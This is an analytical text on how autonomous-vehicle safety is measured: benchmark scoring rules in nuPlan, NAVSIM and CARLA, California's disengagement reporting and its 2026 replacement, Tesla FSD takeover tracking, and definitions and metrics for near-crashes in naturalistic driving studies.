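A planner that covers half the human's distance and does everything else perfectly scores (5 + 2.5 + 4 + 2) / 16, or 0.84. At 21% of the distance, it still scores 0.75. Below 20%, the score is zero, according to *Asynchronous Large Language Model Enhanced Planner for Autonomous Driving* (2024). Karnchanachari and colleagues acknowledge that their measures reward conservative driving.

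The scoring method can reverse the ranking of two planners. UrbanDriver learned to imitate people, while a simpler planner follows the middle of the lane and adjusts its speed to the vehicle ahead. UrbanDriver scores 0.90 and the simpler planner 0.30 when the score measures how closely a plan matches the human's path. When the planner's actions take effect and traffic reacts to them, the simpler planner leads by 0.76 to 0.67. Its advantage here may be partly unfair, since the simulated traffic uses a similar rule.

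An average can also hide one very poor mark. *nuPlan-R* (2025), a newer version of nuPlan with more realistic traffic, adds a metric for the share of scenes in which every core mark exceeds 0.5.

### NAVSIM and the human excuse

NAVSIM reuses part of nuPlan's data for a quicker test. The planner sees the scene once and commits itself to four seconds of driving, which the simulator carries out while the traffic repeats its recorded movements. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, define the original score as:

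collision × drivable area × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

The first two marks work much as in nuPlan. Progress is relative to the distance that a strong rule-based planner could safely cover, and a plan passes on time to collision if that time stays above 0.9 seconds. A plan that keeps the car still scores 7/12, or 0.58, if it passes everything else.

A driver's score depends on the choice of scenes as well as the formula. Dauner and colleagues tested a simulated driver that holds a constant speed in a straight line. It scored 78.7 out of 100 across the ordinary training recordings, because most moments of driving require no decision. It scored 22.4 after they removed the easy scenes and those in which the human driver scored below 80.

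They often traced the humans' low scores to errors in the data, such as a misplaced outline around another vehicle. They left out traffic lights for a similar reason, since the labels frequently showed the human driver running a red light. nuPlan's labelling system infers the colour of a light from the movement of traffic, and it was right 68.7% of the time in a check against about 1,000 hand-labelled frames.

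*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) introduced NAVSIM v2, which adds a second stage with synthetic follow-up scenes. According to *CodeWAM* (2026), the NAVSIM v2 scoring formula adds multipliers for traffic lights and oncoming lanes. It also adds a lane-keeping mark to the weighted average and splits comfort into two marks, each with a weight of 2 out of 16.

The oncoming-lane rule scores a car by how far it travels in the oncoming lane within one second, with full marks below 2 m and zero from 6 m. The rule therefore misses slow driving on the wrong side of the road. A car moving at 14 mph gets zero, but one moving at 4 mph covers less than 2 m in a second and keeps full marks however long it stays there.

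Version 2 also excuses some breaches. If the human driver's path scores zero on a mark, the planner receives full marks for it. This allows for faulty labels and for sensible breaches, such as crossing the centre line to pass a parked lorry. But the planner receives full marks whatever it did. If the human spends a moment in the oncoming lane, the rule excuses a planner that stays there for all four seconds. If the label wrongly shows the human running a red light, the rule also excuses a planner that does run one.

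*When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels* (2026) compared planners' forgiven lane-keeping failures with the path the human driver took. A planner fails the lane-keeping test if it spends long stretches more than 0.5 m from the centre of the lane. Of the forgiven failures in the comparison, 64.0% would still have been failures if the test had used the human's path as the centre line. The planner stayed within 0.5 m of the human's path in only 9.1% of them. Most of the forgiven planners were therefore not copying a necessary manoeuvre.

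The first implementation of the excuse had a bug. The evaluator corrected the individual marks but could leave the total unchanged, so a scene could have full marks on every item but a total of zero. *DriveFuture* (2026) uses different labels for scores from before and after the fix, and *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) states that it used the corrected evaluator. Separately, NAVSIM (2025) cleared its practice leaderboard that April and asked teams to resubmit under a revised score.

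### Borderline cases under each rule

| Behaviour | CARLA 2.1 | nuPlan | NAVSIM v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving slowly | Adds up to 0.4 to the penalty sum at each quarter of the route | Lowers the progress mark, with a score of zero below 20% | Lowers the progress mark |
| Standing still when another car hits from behind | No exemption in the published rules | No penalty | No penalty |
| Drifting harmlessly over a lane line | No penalty listed, if the car stays on the road | No penalty, unless the car travels more than 2 m in an oncoming lane | May lose 2 of 16 marks, and more in an oncoming lane, unless the human did the same |

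Scoring rules need a speed threshold even for "standing still". The Autoware Foundation's *epdms metrics*, an adaptation of the NAVSIM v2 score for open-source driving software, sets it at 0.05 metres per second, about a tenth of a mile per hour. Lane keeping also needs a threshold, and a car 1.9 m wide can fail the test by being 0.5 m off centre in a 3.5 m lane, even though it touches neither line.

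Newer benchmarks keep the general structure and change the details. *nuReasoning* (2026) gives half the weight in its average to similarity to the human's path. It also lists four alternative sets of weights, so readers can check whether a ranking depends on the weights chosen.

### Agreement between simulators, and with the road

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares NAVSIM scores with results from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes on which the software drives continuously and traffic reacts. Across eight systems, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation with the Bench2Drive ranking was 0.83 for progress alone and 0.45 for the collision mark, partly because the collision marks were all between 97.8 and 99.5 and so barely distinguished the systems.

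The largest difference in ranking was for SafeDrive, which had the best collision score but fell from third place on NAVSIM to fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to penalties for slow driving. This is doubtful, because they also say they used the Bench2Drive protocol, which reports slowness separately from the driving score. The correlation itself is also uncertain, because it is based on only eight systems, whose published results came from several papers.

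*NAVSIM* (2024) likewise found that its score tracked results in a longer, continuous simulation better than the older measure, closeness to the human driver's path. Both studies compare one simulation with another, so neither shows that a high score predicts safe driving on a road. Testing that would require simulator scores and road records for the same software versions, with enough miles to measure serious events. NAVSIM's main test set has 12,146 four-second scenes, or about 13.5 hours of driving. At 20 mph, that is 270 miles of deliberately difficult driving, whereas evaluators usually count road crashes per million miles.

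Complete information eliminates measurement errors, but only CARLA has it, because its world is artificial. nuPlan and NAVSIM inherit errors from their recordings, and NAVSIM users have reported since 2024 that scores can vary depending on the computer that calculates them. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse also describes false collisions caused by labelling errors in Waymo's benchmark for simulated traffic, where collisions and off-road driving determine half the score.

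Even when a simulator records every movement exactly, a system's score depends on the scoring rule. Wang and colleagues cite a system called Hydra-NeXt that scores 65.89 in CARLA when slow driving reduces the driving score, and 73.86 when the benchmark reports slowness separately and allows more time. The difference of about eight points comes from a decision about how much slowness should matter.

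## Takeovers by safety drivers

In simulation, a car that is about to hit something hits it, and the scoring rule records a collision. On a public road, a safety driver usually takes control from the ADS first. This is called a takeover, and nobody sees what would have happened without it.

Many takeovers do not prevent an incident. A driver may take over because a sensor has failed or the car is heading for a cyclist, but also as a precaution, such as when a lorry ahead is weaving. Other takeovers are routine, such as when the test plan calls for one or the car reaches the end of its route. All of these can look much the same in the car's log, since in each case the ADS switches off.

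The count also depends on what companies tell their drivers. Suppose two companies run identical software, but one tells its drivers to step in at the first doubt while the other tells them to wait. The more cautious company will have more takeovers and look worse.

### California's disengagement reports

For about a decade, the main public record of takeovers came from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which called them disengagements. The DMV has required companies with testing permits to report them since 2014, according to its *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). Claims Journal (2020) described the reports as the only standardised measure of the technology available to the US public, and noted that the companies filing them had begun to question their value.

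The legal definition, in the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, covered cases where the technology had failed or where safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. A takeover at the end of a route therefore did not count. In other cases it was hard to say whether safety required the takeover, for example when a driver braked for a pedestrian whom the ADS had already detected. Each company decided this itself, and a commentator in Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) complained that different teams reported different things.

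Disengagement rates varied widely between companies from the start. In the first reports, published in January 2016, Nissan had 106 disengagements in 1,485 miles, or one every 14 miles. Google had 341 in about 424,000 miles, or one every 1,240. For the following year, IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* gives a total of 2,578 disengagements at nine companies. Waymo, which Google's parent company had spun out, drove over 95% of the miles but had 124 of the disengagements. None of the 2,578 resulted in an accident.

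The last full set of annual reports covers December 2024 to November 2025. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* lists these totals:

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Zoox's figure is 94 times Nuro's, a gap too large to be explained by chance. Zoox had only 20 takeovers, so its underlying figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 39,000 to 99,000 miles, but even the low end is 60 times Nuro's. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that opposes a ballot measure backed by Nuro's partner Uber, treats the gap as evidence that Nuro's technology is unproven. That may be right, but Nuro's cars could also have driven on more difficult streets, or Nuro could have reported a larger share of its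 takeovers than Zoox did. The DMV warns that it did not design the reports for comparing companies.

Following one company over time avoids only some of these problems. Waymo reported about 11,000 miles per disengagement in the figures Robohub discussed in 2019. For 2020 it reported 29,945, according to *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021). The 2025 figure is about a third lower than the 2020 figure. Waymo's driving may have got worse, but a change in what it was testing is at least as likely an explanation. Companies do not have to report disengagements under a deployment permit, so the figures leave out Waymo's established commercial service.

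The average distance between takeovers also depends on which miles are counted. The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024) gives a total of 9.07 million test miles for the year, including 5.80 million with a safety driver aboard. Dividing the total, instead of those 5.80 million miles, by the number of safety drivers' takeovers would make the average distance 56% longer.

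### The replacement for disengagements

California's DMV ended disengagement reports with the rules it adopted on 28 April 2026 and summarised in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies testing with safety drivers must now report each time a driver takes over in response to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of driving, such as steering, braking and watching the road.

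The January version of the rules, California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), defines such a failure as a malfunction that prevents the ADS from reliably performing its part of the driving task on a sustained basis. The malfunction can be in the ADS or another vehicle system, and the definition includes cases where the ADS's performance is "degraded or inhibited". Each month, companies must report the time, place and cause of every such takeover, along with their test mileage. This requirement begins 120 days after the rules take effect, so late August 2026 at the earliest. Separate reports cover hard braking and, for driverless testing, immobilisations.

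The new category excludes takeovers made for convenience or as a precaution when nothing has malfunctioned. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the agency removed the old reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The agency accepted the industry's argument that disengagements often happen for routine reasons and are less connected with safety than system failures or immobilisations. California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* attributes the change to commenters who wanted to avoid "overreporting" of routine takeovers.

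This criticism of the old rule is not entirely fair. The DMV says the rule covered any deactivation of the ADS, including routine and precautionary ones, but the legal text covered only failures and takeovers needed for safety. The DMV's description is closer to a wider definition that it proposed in 2025 and then dropped, which would have included any takeover the driver thought appropriate, except for planned tests and arrivals at the edge of the permitted area.

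The new term is supposed to focus on real failures, but it still leaves a lot to judgement, as these invented cases show:

| Takeover | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor fails and the driver takes over | Counts | Counts |
| The route ends | Does not count | Does not count |
| The driver takes over near a school, just in case | Counts if safety required it | Does not count |
| The ADS brakes hard for a plastic bag and the driver takes over | Counts if safety required it | Counts if misjudging the bag was a malfunction |
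| The ADS pulls out in front of a cyclist and the driver brakes | Counts | Counts if pulling out was a malfunction |

The cyclist is the most worrying case, because the software may have worked exactly as its engineers built it and still made a terrible decision. The definition does not settle whether the company must report this takeover. Engineers often distinguish a malfunction from an inadequate design, and California's rules do the same elsewhere by requiring evidence of both "functional safety" and "safety of the intended function". A company could therefore argue in good faith that it need not report the takeover. But the list of possible causes includes weather and the actions of other road users, which suggests that the DMV had a broader meaning in mind.

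It also makes the company's decision harder for outsiders to check. They can watch a video and argue about whether safety required a takeover, but they can rarely tell whether the software malfunctioned. San Francisco's transport agency objected to a similar problem in the definition of immobilisation, which depends on whether a vehicle is in an "active" lane. It argued that companies should not have room for "subjective judgments" about that word (SFMTA, 2025). The DMV can demand sensor data from the 30 seconds before a reported failure, but if a company decides that a takeover does not qualify, the DMV may never learn of it.

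The new rule should reduce the penalty for having cautious drivers. It leaves at least as much room for judgement as the old rule, and probably more for bad decisions by working software.

### Simulating what would have happened

Developers can also use counterfactual simulation to separate important takeovers from routine ones. They load the recorded scene into a simulator, remove the safety driver's action and let the ADS continue. If the simulated car hits something, they can estimate the severity from the speed and angle of impact, using injury-risk functions like Wang's.

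The developer can rerun the ADS software to see what it would have done without the takeover, but cannot do the same for the other people in the scene. The recording shows how they behaved around the ADS only up to the takeover. After that, they were responding to the safety driver, who may have braked or swerved when the ADS would not have. Replaying their recorded movements can therefore produce false collisions, as in nuPlan, or hide real ones. The developer can instead model how people react, but the result then depends on how alert the developer assumes they are.

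Suppose the ADS starts to turn across the path of an oncoming car, which is 30 metres away and travelling at 30 mph. The safety driver stops the turn. Without the takeover, the robotaxi would have blocked the lane. If the other driver brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the simulated outcome depends on the reaction time:

| Oncoming driver | Simulated outcome |
|---|---|
| Does not react | Hits the robotaxi at 30 mph |
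| Brakes after 1.5 seconds | Hits the robotaxi at about 18 mph |
| Brakes after 1 second | Stops 1.6 metres short |

Half a second of assumed reaction time decides whether this takeover prevented a collision. The ADS made the same mistake in every row.

The best-known published example is *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), by Schwall, Daniel and colleagues at Waymo. It covers 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, almost all of them in 2019 with safety drivers aboard. Waymo's cars had 18 actual contacts with other road users or objects. Simulations of the takeovers showed another 29 contacts that the safety drivers had apparently prevented. The rate is about 3.0 contacts per million miles for actual contacts alone and 7.7 with the simulated ones included.

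According to the paper, none of the 47 events would be expected to cause severe or life-threatening injuries, but eight were serious enough to deploy an air bag or make deployment likely. Including the simulated contacts made Waymo's record look worse, so the company was not using simulation to hide takeovers. But Waymo chose the simulation's assumptions, and more attentive simulated drivers would have produced fewer or less severe contacts.

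A company could also use simulation to argue that a takeover was harmless and leave it out of a report. California's new rules forbid this for system failures, which companies must report "irrespective of the results of simulations".

### "Critical" takeovers in Tesla's supervised system

California's reports never covered Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, operating as a Level 2 system, which the driver must watch continuously. Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, reports that Tesla measures the distance between takeovers but does not publish it. Most published figures therefore come from volunteers, who log problems on the car's screen during a trip and upload them later, as Fortune (2025) describes.

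The volunteers use definitions from the FSD Community Tracker. A takeover is critical if it involves a safety issue, such as the car running a red light, driving on the wrong side of the road or being about to have an accident. It is non-critical if the car is in the wrong lane or is discourteous to another driver. The list of safety issues ends with "unsafe action", so each owner decides unclear cases. If the car is late to stop for a pedestrian, one owner might take over and call it critical, while another might wait to see whether the car brakes.

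The results vary enormously, partly because the software has improved and partly because of what people count:

| FSD version | What people counted | Miles per event |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5, professional road test in 2024 | Any intervention | 13 |
| 12.5, tracker average | Critical takeovers | 183 |
| 13, tracker in early 2025 | Critical takeovers | 489 |
| 13.2.9, tracker in mid-2025 | Critical takeovers | 340 |
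| 14, tracker in June 2026 | Critical takeovers | About 1,950 |

The first row comes from AMCI Testing, an independent firm whose drivers covered more than 1,000 miles and intervened over 75 times. Its figure is about one-fourteenth of the tracker's for the same generation of software. Both figures can be accurate, because the firm counted every intervention it thought necessary.

The kind of road also makes a large difference. Fortune (2025) reported that counting only city driving cut one tracker figure to 40 miles. The figure for the same software can also change as more data arrive. Electrek noted that the tracker's highway figure for version 13 fell from 723 to 624 miles when the mileage recorded for that version almost doubled.

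The number of miles per critical takeover is unstable when critical takeovers are rare, as the figures for version 14 show. In *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, Roth examined an apparent peak of 9,300 city miles per critical takeover for version 14.1, which came from a small group of early users. If a group drives 9,300 miles with one critical takeover, a second one the next day halves the figure, although the software is the same. Roth concludes that the later fall in the figure resulted mostly from this sparse early data.

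The evidence for that conclusion is reasonable but limited. Leaving out people who had driven less than 50 miles barely changed the share of drives without a critical takeover, so inexperienced users do not seem to explain the fall. But only 17 people had usable data for both versions 13 and 14, and all of them had at least one critical takeover on each. Roth also describes version 14 as five to eight times better than version 13. The latest figure of 1,950 miles is about five times the 395 miles that Roth gives for version 13.2.9.

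Roth then compares the tracker with Waymo's record of roughly 30,000 city miles per disengagement before it removed safety drivers. Waymo's figure reflects trained drivers and what the company chose to report, whereas Tesla's reflects what volunteers felt was unsafe. The gap between the companies could be larger or smaller under a shared definition.

Tesla's own target has a similar problem, because not every critical takeover prevents a collision. The company's head of FSD has said that unsupervised driving requires as many miles per critical takeover as humans drive between collisions, which Electrek puts at 700,000. If one in 50 critical takeovers prevented a collision, version 14 would collide once every 97,500 miles without its drivers' help. If one in 500 did, the distance would be 975,000 miles, which exceeds the target. Version 14 would match the target at about one in 359. Finding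 the real proportion would require simulating what would have happened without each takeover.

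## Near-collisions in video and sensor data

A takeover shows that a safety driver was worried, but not how close a collision was. Researchers who study human drivers have tried to measure closeness directly by counting near-crashes. A near-crash is an event without contact in which someone had to manoeuvre rapidly to avoid a collision.

Near-crashes are useful because they are much more common than serious crashes. Britain had one death or serious injury for every 13 million miles driven in 2019, according to figures Reed quotes. A trial fleet that covers 100,000 miles would probably have none, even if it drove much worse than people do. Over the same distance, the drivers in the best-known near-crash study would have had about 38 near-crashes, which is enough to detect a large difference between their near-crash rate and the fleet's.

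### How researchers find near-crashes

In a naturalistic driving study, researchers fit cameras and sensors to cars and record people's everyday driving for months. There is too much video for people to watch it all, so software searches the sensor data using rules called triggers, which flag unusual motion such as hard braking. Trained reviewers then watch the video around each flagged moment and decide what happened.

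The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (VTTI) ran the 100-Car study in the early 2000s, covering about two million miles around Washington, DC. Its researchers defined a crash as any contact, at any speed, that transfers or dissipates kinetic energy. A near-crash required an evasive manoeuvre that approached the limits of the vehicle's capabilities. *A General Measure of Collision Hazard in Traffic* (Antonsson, 2024) gives the guideline thresholds for a near-crash as braking above 0.5 g or sideways acceleration above 0.4 g, where 1 g is 9.8 metres per second squared. An incident required a milder response that was still stronger than a normal manoeuvre.

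In the AAA Foundation's *How Risky Is It* (2024), reviewers found 69 crashes, 761 near-crashes and 8,295 incidents. Only 12 of the crashes appeared in police reports. The triggers for review included braking at 0.6 g or more, sideways acceleration of 0.7 g or more, and milder braking when the vehicle ahead was four seconds away or less. The researchers set these thresholds low to avoid missing events, so the reviewers had to check more than 110,000 flagged moments to find about 10,500 worth recording.

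The second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2) used the same method on a much larger scale, with about 3,400 drivers at six US sites between 2010 and 2013. Hankey, Perez and McClafferty (2016), in *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database*, report 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes. Their definition of a near-crash has four conditions: the car hits nothing and stays on the road, the driver does not plan the manoeuvre, someone needs to take evasive action, and the action has to be rapid. None of the conditions involves the vehicle's limits. Their definition of a crash includes unplanned departures from the road, even by one tyre.

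Most of the flagged moments in SHRP 2 were also false alarms:

| Trigger | Threshold | Share that reviewers confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | 0.65 g | 22% |
| Driver presses a button to report an event | None | 15% |
| Braking on a motorway | 0.3 g | 8% |
| Anti-lock brakes activate | None | 4% |
| Sideways acceleration | 0.75 g for 0.2 seconds | 2% |

About half of the confirmed hard-braking events were conflicts too mild to be near-crashes, so only about one in nine hard-braking flags marked a crash or near-crash. California's new hard-braking reports may therefore also include many events that were not near-crashes.

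Triggers also miss events. Hankey and colleagues give the example of another vehicle almost hitting the side of the participant's car. If the participant neither brakes nor swerves, the event may enter the data only because the participant pressed the button, and a robotaxi has no driver to do that.

The number of near-crashes depends heavily on how thoroughly researchers search. McClafferty and Walker (2024), in *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity*, put SHRP 2's total distance at more than 35 million miles and its near-crashes at nearly 7,000, far more than the 2016 count for the same driving:

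| | 100-Car | SHRP 2, 2016 count | SHRP 2, 2024 count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per million miles | 35 | 44 | About 44 |
| Near-crashes per million miles | 380 | 77 | About 200 |
| Near-crashes per crash | 11 | 1.7 | About 4.5 |

The increase presumably came from reviewing more of the flagged moments. Hankey and colleagues had concentrated on finding crashes and expected to miss many near-crashes. (Accounts of the same study also differ on the ratio. Antonsson gives roughly 30 near-crashes per crash for the 100-Car study, but the study's totals give 11.) Compared with the 2016 rate, the rate for a robotaxi fleet whose software checks every second of driving would look much worse simply because the search was more thorough.

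### How often reviewers agree

Checking video is slow and expensive, and *Using Functional Classification to Enhance Naturalistic Driving Data Crash/Near Crash Algorithms* (2015) notes that it may also be prone to error. VTTI therefore tested the SHRP 2 reviewers against answers agreed by senior staff. For each crash or near-crash, a reviewer recorded 75 details, which matched the senior staff's answers 88% of the time. When reviewers saw the same event again in a later test, they repeated their earlier answers 91% of the time.

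Agreement with the experts was lowest for traffic density, at 63%. It was between 70% and 80% for what the vehicles were doing beforehand, what evasive action the participant took and how close the event was to a junction. The averages make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the 75 details include easy ones, such as whether an air bag deployed. The tests also seem to have used only events that had passed the initial screening, so they reveal little about how often two reviewers would disagree on whether a near-crash had happened.

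McClafferty and Walker tested a harder judgement, the severity of a near-crash. Three experienced reviewers independently placed each event on a four-level scale. They began with almost no guidance, then used written rules based on closing speed, time to collision and the vulnerability of the people involved. The last row of this table shows what three people choosing levels at random would achieve:

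| Test | Events | All three agree | At least two agree | All within one level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gut feeling | 76 | 22% | 75% | 66% |
| First written rules | 32 | 9% | 66% | 53% |
| Revised rules with examples | 32 | 25% | 94% | 75% |
| Final test, same rules | 100 | 32% | 85% | 77% |
| Random choice | | 6% | 62.5% | 34% |

McClafferty and Walker conclude that people can apply the scale reliably, which is a stronger claim than their results support. The rules and training did help, but 85% agreement is less impressive given that at least two of the three reviewers would match 62.5% of the time if they chose at random. All three agreed on fewer than a third of the events in the final test.

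In one event from the gut-feeling test, an oncoming car drifted slightly over the line and the participant swerved a little. One reviewer gave this the lowest severity, noting that the participant had reacted correctly. Another gave it the highest because of the crash the participant had avoided. The reviewers disagreed about whether to grade the event or its possible consequences, a problem that also affects severity scales for crashes.

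In the final test, reviewers disagreed most about conflicts with vulnerable road users, with an average of 1.5 levels between the highest and lowest ratings. The average was 1.3 levels for reversing vehicles and for road departures, but only 0.7 for rear-end conflicts. McClafferty and Walker suggest that the first three kinds are more varied and harder to see from the car's cameras. A robotaxi's sensors cover every direction, which should help reviewers see these events. But a robotaxi in a dense city meets pedestrians and cyclists constantly, so many of its near-crashes would be of the kind reviewers grade least consistently.

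### Two vocabularies for conflicts

ISO's *Naturalistic driving studies* (2018), a technical report with the number ISO/TR 21974-1, provides a common vocabulary for reviewers. It divides conflicts into three classes:

- **Trajectory conflict.** Two or more road users or objects are on course to collide.
- **Single-vehicle conflict.** A vehicle loses control or comes too close to the edge of the road.
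- **Proximity conflict.** Two road users, or a road user and an object, come dangerously close without being on course to collide.

A trajectory conflict without contact is a near-crash if it was urgent, and a crash-relevant conflict if it was less urgent. ISO defines urgency as the braking or steering needed to avoid the crash, relative to the most the people and vehicles responding could manage. The driver's actual response does not affect the classification, so braking hard in a mild conflict does not make it a near-crash. ISO acknowledges that reviewers will normally have to judge urgency by eye.

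In a near-collision, at least one of those involved must also not have intended the conflict. If a driver knowingly passes just behind a cyclist who is also aware of the car, that is not a near-collision. Intent is harder to judge for an ADS. Video may show a human driver looking startled or looking away from the road, but a reviewer needs an ADS's internal records to learn whether it had detected the cyclist.

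TRL's taxonomy, which Reed wrote for low-speed automated vehicles such as shuttles, adapts the 100-Car definitions and adds traffic violations:

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Collision | Any contact that measurably transfers or dissipates kinetic energy, graded on five levels |
| Near-collision | Someone has to make a rapid evasive manoeuvre |
| Safety critical event | Someone has to make a milder manoeuvre that is still stronger than normal |
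| Proximity conflict | For example, a shuttle overtakes a cyclist too closely and neither reacts |
| Non-conflict critical incident | For example, a shuttle veers briefly into an empty oncoming lane |
| Safety-relevant violation | For example, running a red light |
| Road rule violation | For example, stopping in a yellow box junction |

Reed sets no numerical threshold for a rapid evasive manoeuvre, because the right value depends on the vehicle and how people use it. This makes sense for a shuttle with standing passengers, who could be thrown to the floor by braking that would be unremarkable in a car. But if each operator chooses its own threshold, outsiders cannot compare operators' counts of these manoeuvres.

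Reed's definition also compares the manoeuvre with "normal operation", so hard braking is less likely to count if the vehicle does it routinely. The 100-Car Study had a similar rule for incidents, treating a control input as normal if it fell within the 95% confidence limit for the same driver (Reed gives the figure as 99%). Under such a rule, an update that makes an ADS drive more smoothly could increase the number of events, because a hard stop that used to count as normal no longer would.

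These invented cases show where the vocabularies differ:

| Case | SHRP 2 | ISO | TRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robotaxi clips a kerb on a tight turn | Crash | Single-vehicle conflict, but not a crash | Collision |
| It brakes for a plastic bag, and the driver behind only just stops in time | Near-crash | Near-crash | Near-collision |
| It brakes for the bag with nobody behind | Not a near-crash | No conflict | Probably a non-conflict critical incident |
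| It narrowly misses a cyclist it has not detected, and neither reacts | No clear category | Proximity conflict | Proximity conflict |

The number of near-crashes per crash depends heavily on whether kerb strikes count as crashes. Low-risk tyre strikes, such as clipping a kerb on a tight turn, account for 637 of the 1,541 crashes in SHRP 2's public database. Excluding them would raise the number of near-crashes per crash from about 1.8 to 3.0.

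### Measures computed from speed and distance

An ADS continually estimates the positions and speeds of the road users around it. Evaluators can use these estimates to calculate how close the vehicle came to a collision, which avoids disagreements between reviewers. Evaluators still have to choose a measure and a threshold.

Suppose a robotaxi is 18 metres behind a slower car and closing at 10 metres per second. Its time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, 18/10, or 1.8 seconds. Its required deceleration is the constant braking that would just prevent contact if the other car kept its speed. This is the closing speed squared, divided by twice the gap:

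10² / (2 × 18) = 2.8 metres per second squared

This counts as an event at a cutoff of 2 seconds but not at 1.5 seconds. Both cutoffs have some support. McClafferty and Walker explain that Hydén used 1.5 seconds in 1987 to define a serious conflict, and that VTTI's near-crashes often leave 2 seconds or less to respond, though this is not a strict limit. The required deceleration is 0.28 g, which is below both of SHRP 2's braking thresholds, so a driver who braked no harder than necessary would not reach either one.

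Road conditions can change the classification too. If the robotaxi can brake at 8 metres per second squared on a dry road, it needs about 35% of its braking capacity. If it can brake at only 3 on ice, it needs 93%, which would make the event a near-crash under ISO's definition. The time to collision is 1.8 seconds in both cases.

Time to collision can also flag ordinary driving. Suppose a car brakes steadily at 2.5 metres per second squared and stops 2 metres behind a stationary car at a red light. When it has slowed to 3.2 metres per second, the gap is 4 metres and the time to collision is just under 1.3 seconds. An evaluator who uses the lowest value during the approach would count this gentle stop as an event at either cutoff. Hydén's measure avoids this by using the time to collision when evasive action begins. If the car in this example started braking at 30 mph, that would be 2.8 seconds.

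Antonsson points out that a short time to collision does not necessarily mean serious danger. A parking car that is 2 metres from a wall and moving at 2 metres per second has a time to collision of 1 second, but needs to brake at only 1 metre per second squared to stop in time. A car that is 60 metres from a stationary lorry and moving at 30 metres per second has a time to collision of 2 seconds, but needs to brake at 7.5 metres per second squared. Judged by time to collision alone, the parking manoeuvre would be rated more dangerous than the approach to the lorry.

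When two paths cross, evaluators can use post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving the area where the paths cross and the other entering it. If a cyclist leaves that area 0.8 seconds before a robotaxi enters it, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds, even if the two were never on course to collide. But if the robotaxi stops abruptly to let the cyclist pass and then waits 3 seconds, the post-encroachment time is more than 3 seconds and evaluators would not count the near-crash. ISO recommends post-encroachment time for grading some proximity conflicts, but leaves the cutoff to further research.

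None of these measures will catch a robotaxi that is following 3 metres behind another car at 70 mph, as long as both keep the same speed. A safe-distance rule will, because it asks whether the follower could stop if the car ahead braked suddenly. A simple version is:

safe distance = vt + v²/(2b) − u²/(2c)

Here v and u are the speeds of the follower and the car ahead, t is the follower's response time, and b and c are their braking rates. If both cars are travelling at 30 mph, the follower responds in one second and brakes at 4 m/s², and the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², the safe distance is about 25 metres. If the follower brakes at 6 m/s², it is about 17 metres. A 20-metre gap, which is ordinary in city traffic, therefore breaks the rule if the follower is assumed to brake at 4 m/s² but satisfies it at 6 m/s².

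Grading safe-distance violations by severity would help, since being a metre too close in slow traffic is not really a near-crash. *Operational Safety Assessment Methodology Framework* (Como, 2022) proposes severity scores for safe-distance violations and other safety measures, and tests them in simulation and at a real intersection in Arizona.

Other measures combine closeness with the harm a collision would cause. Extended Delta-V, which McClafferty and Walker describe, estimates how much each road user's speed would change in the collision. It gives a conflict with a pedestrian more weight than one with a car when the time to collision is the same, but the evaluator must assume how hard people would have braked. Antonsson proposes a continuous score based on distance and relative speed. Antonsson, whose company has applied for patents on the score, leaves the evidence that it predicts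 collisions to a future publication.

### Near-crashes as predictors of crashes

In 1931 Heinrich analysed workplace accidents and proposed that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Reed finds a similar pattern on British roads, with about 15 serious and 63 slight injuries for every death in 2020. Milder outcomes are more common, but halving the mild events would not necessarily halve the serious ones, and Reed warns that their causes may be very different.

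Guo and colleagues provided more direct evidence in 2010, using data from the 100-Car study. According to McClafferty and Walker's summary, near-crashes and crashes appeared to have similar causes, and their frequencies were strongly related. Adding near-crashes made estimates of risk much more precise, and any bias they introduced was consistent.

Later evidence suggests that the causes of crashes and near-crashes differ. According to *Applying the Crash Trifecta Approach to SHRP 2 Data*, unsafe driving combined with a brief lapse in attention contributed to over 25% of crashes but only 5% of near-crashes. This is unsurprising, because a near-crash requires someone to react in time. A driver who is looking at a phone when traffic stops is more likely to crash than to have a near-crash.

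Similarly, in the 100-Car data, all 14 crashes in conflicts with a vehicle ahead happened when that vehicle had stopped, whereas most of the milder conflicts involved a moving one. A change that prevented the milder conflicts could therefore fail to prevent most of the crashes. Near-crashes can still help identify riskier drivers, since drivers who have them often may also crash more often, but they are weaker evidence of how many crashes a particular change would prevent.

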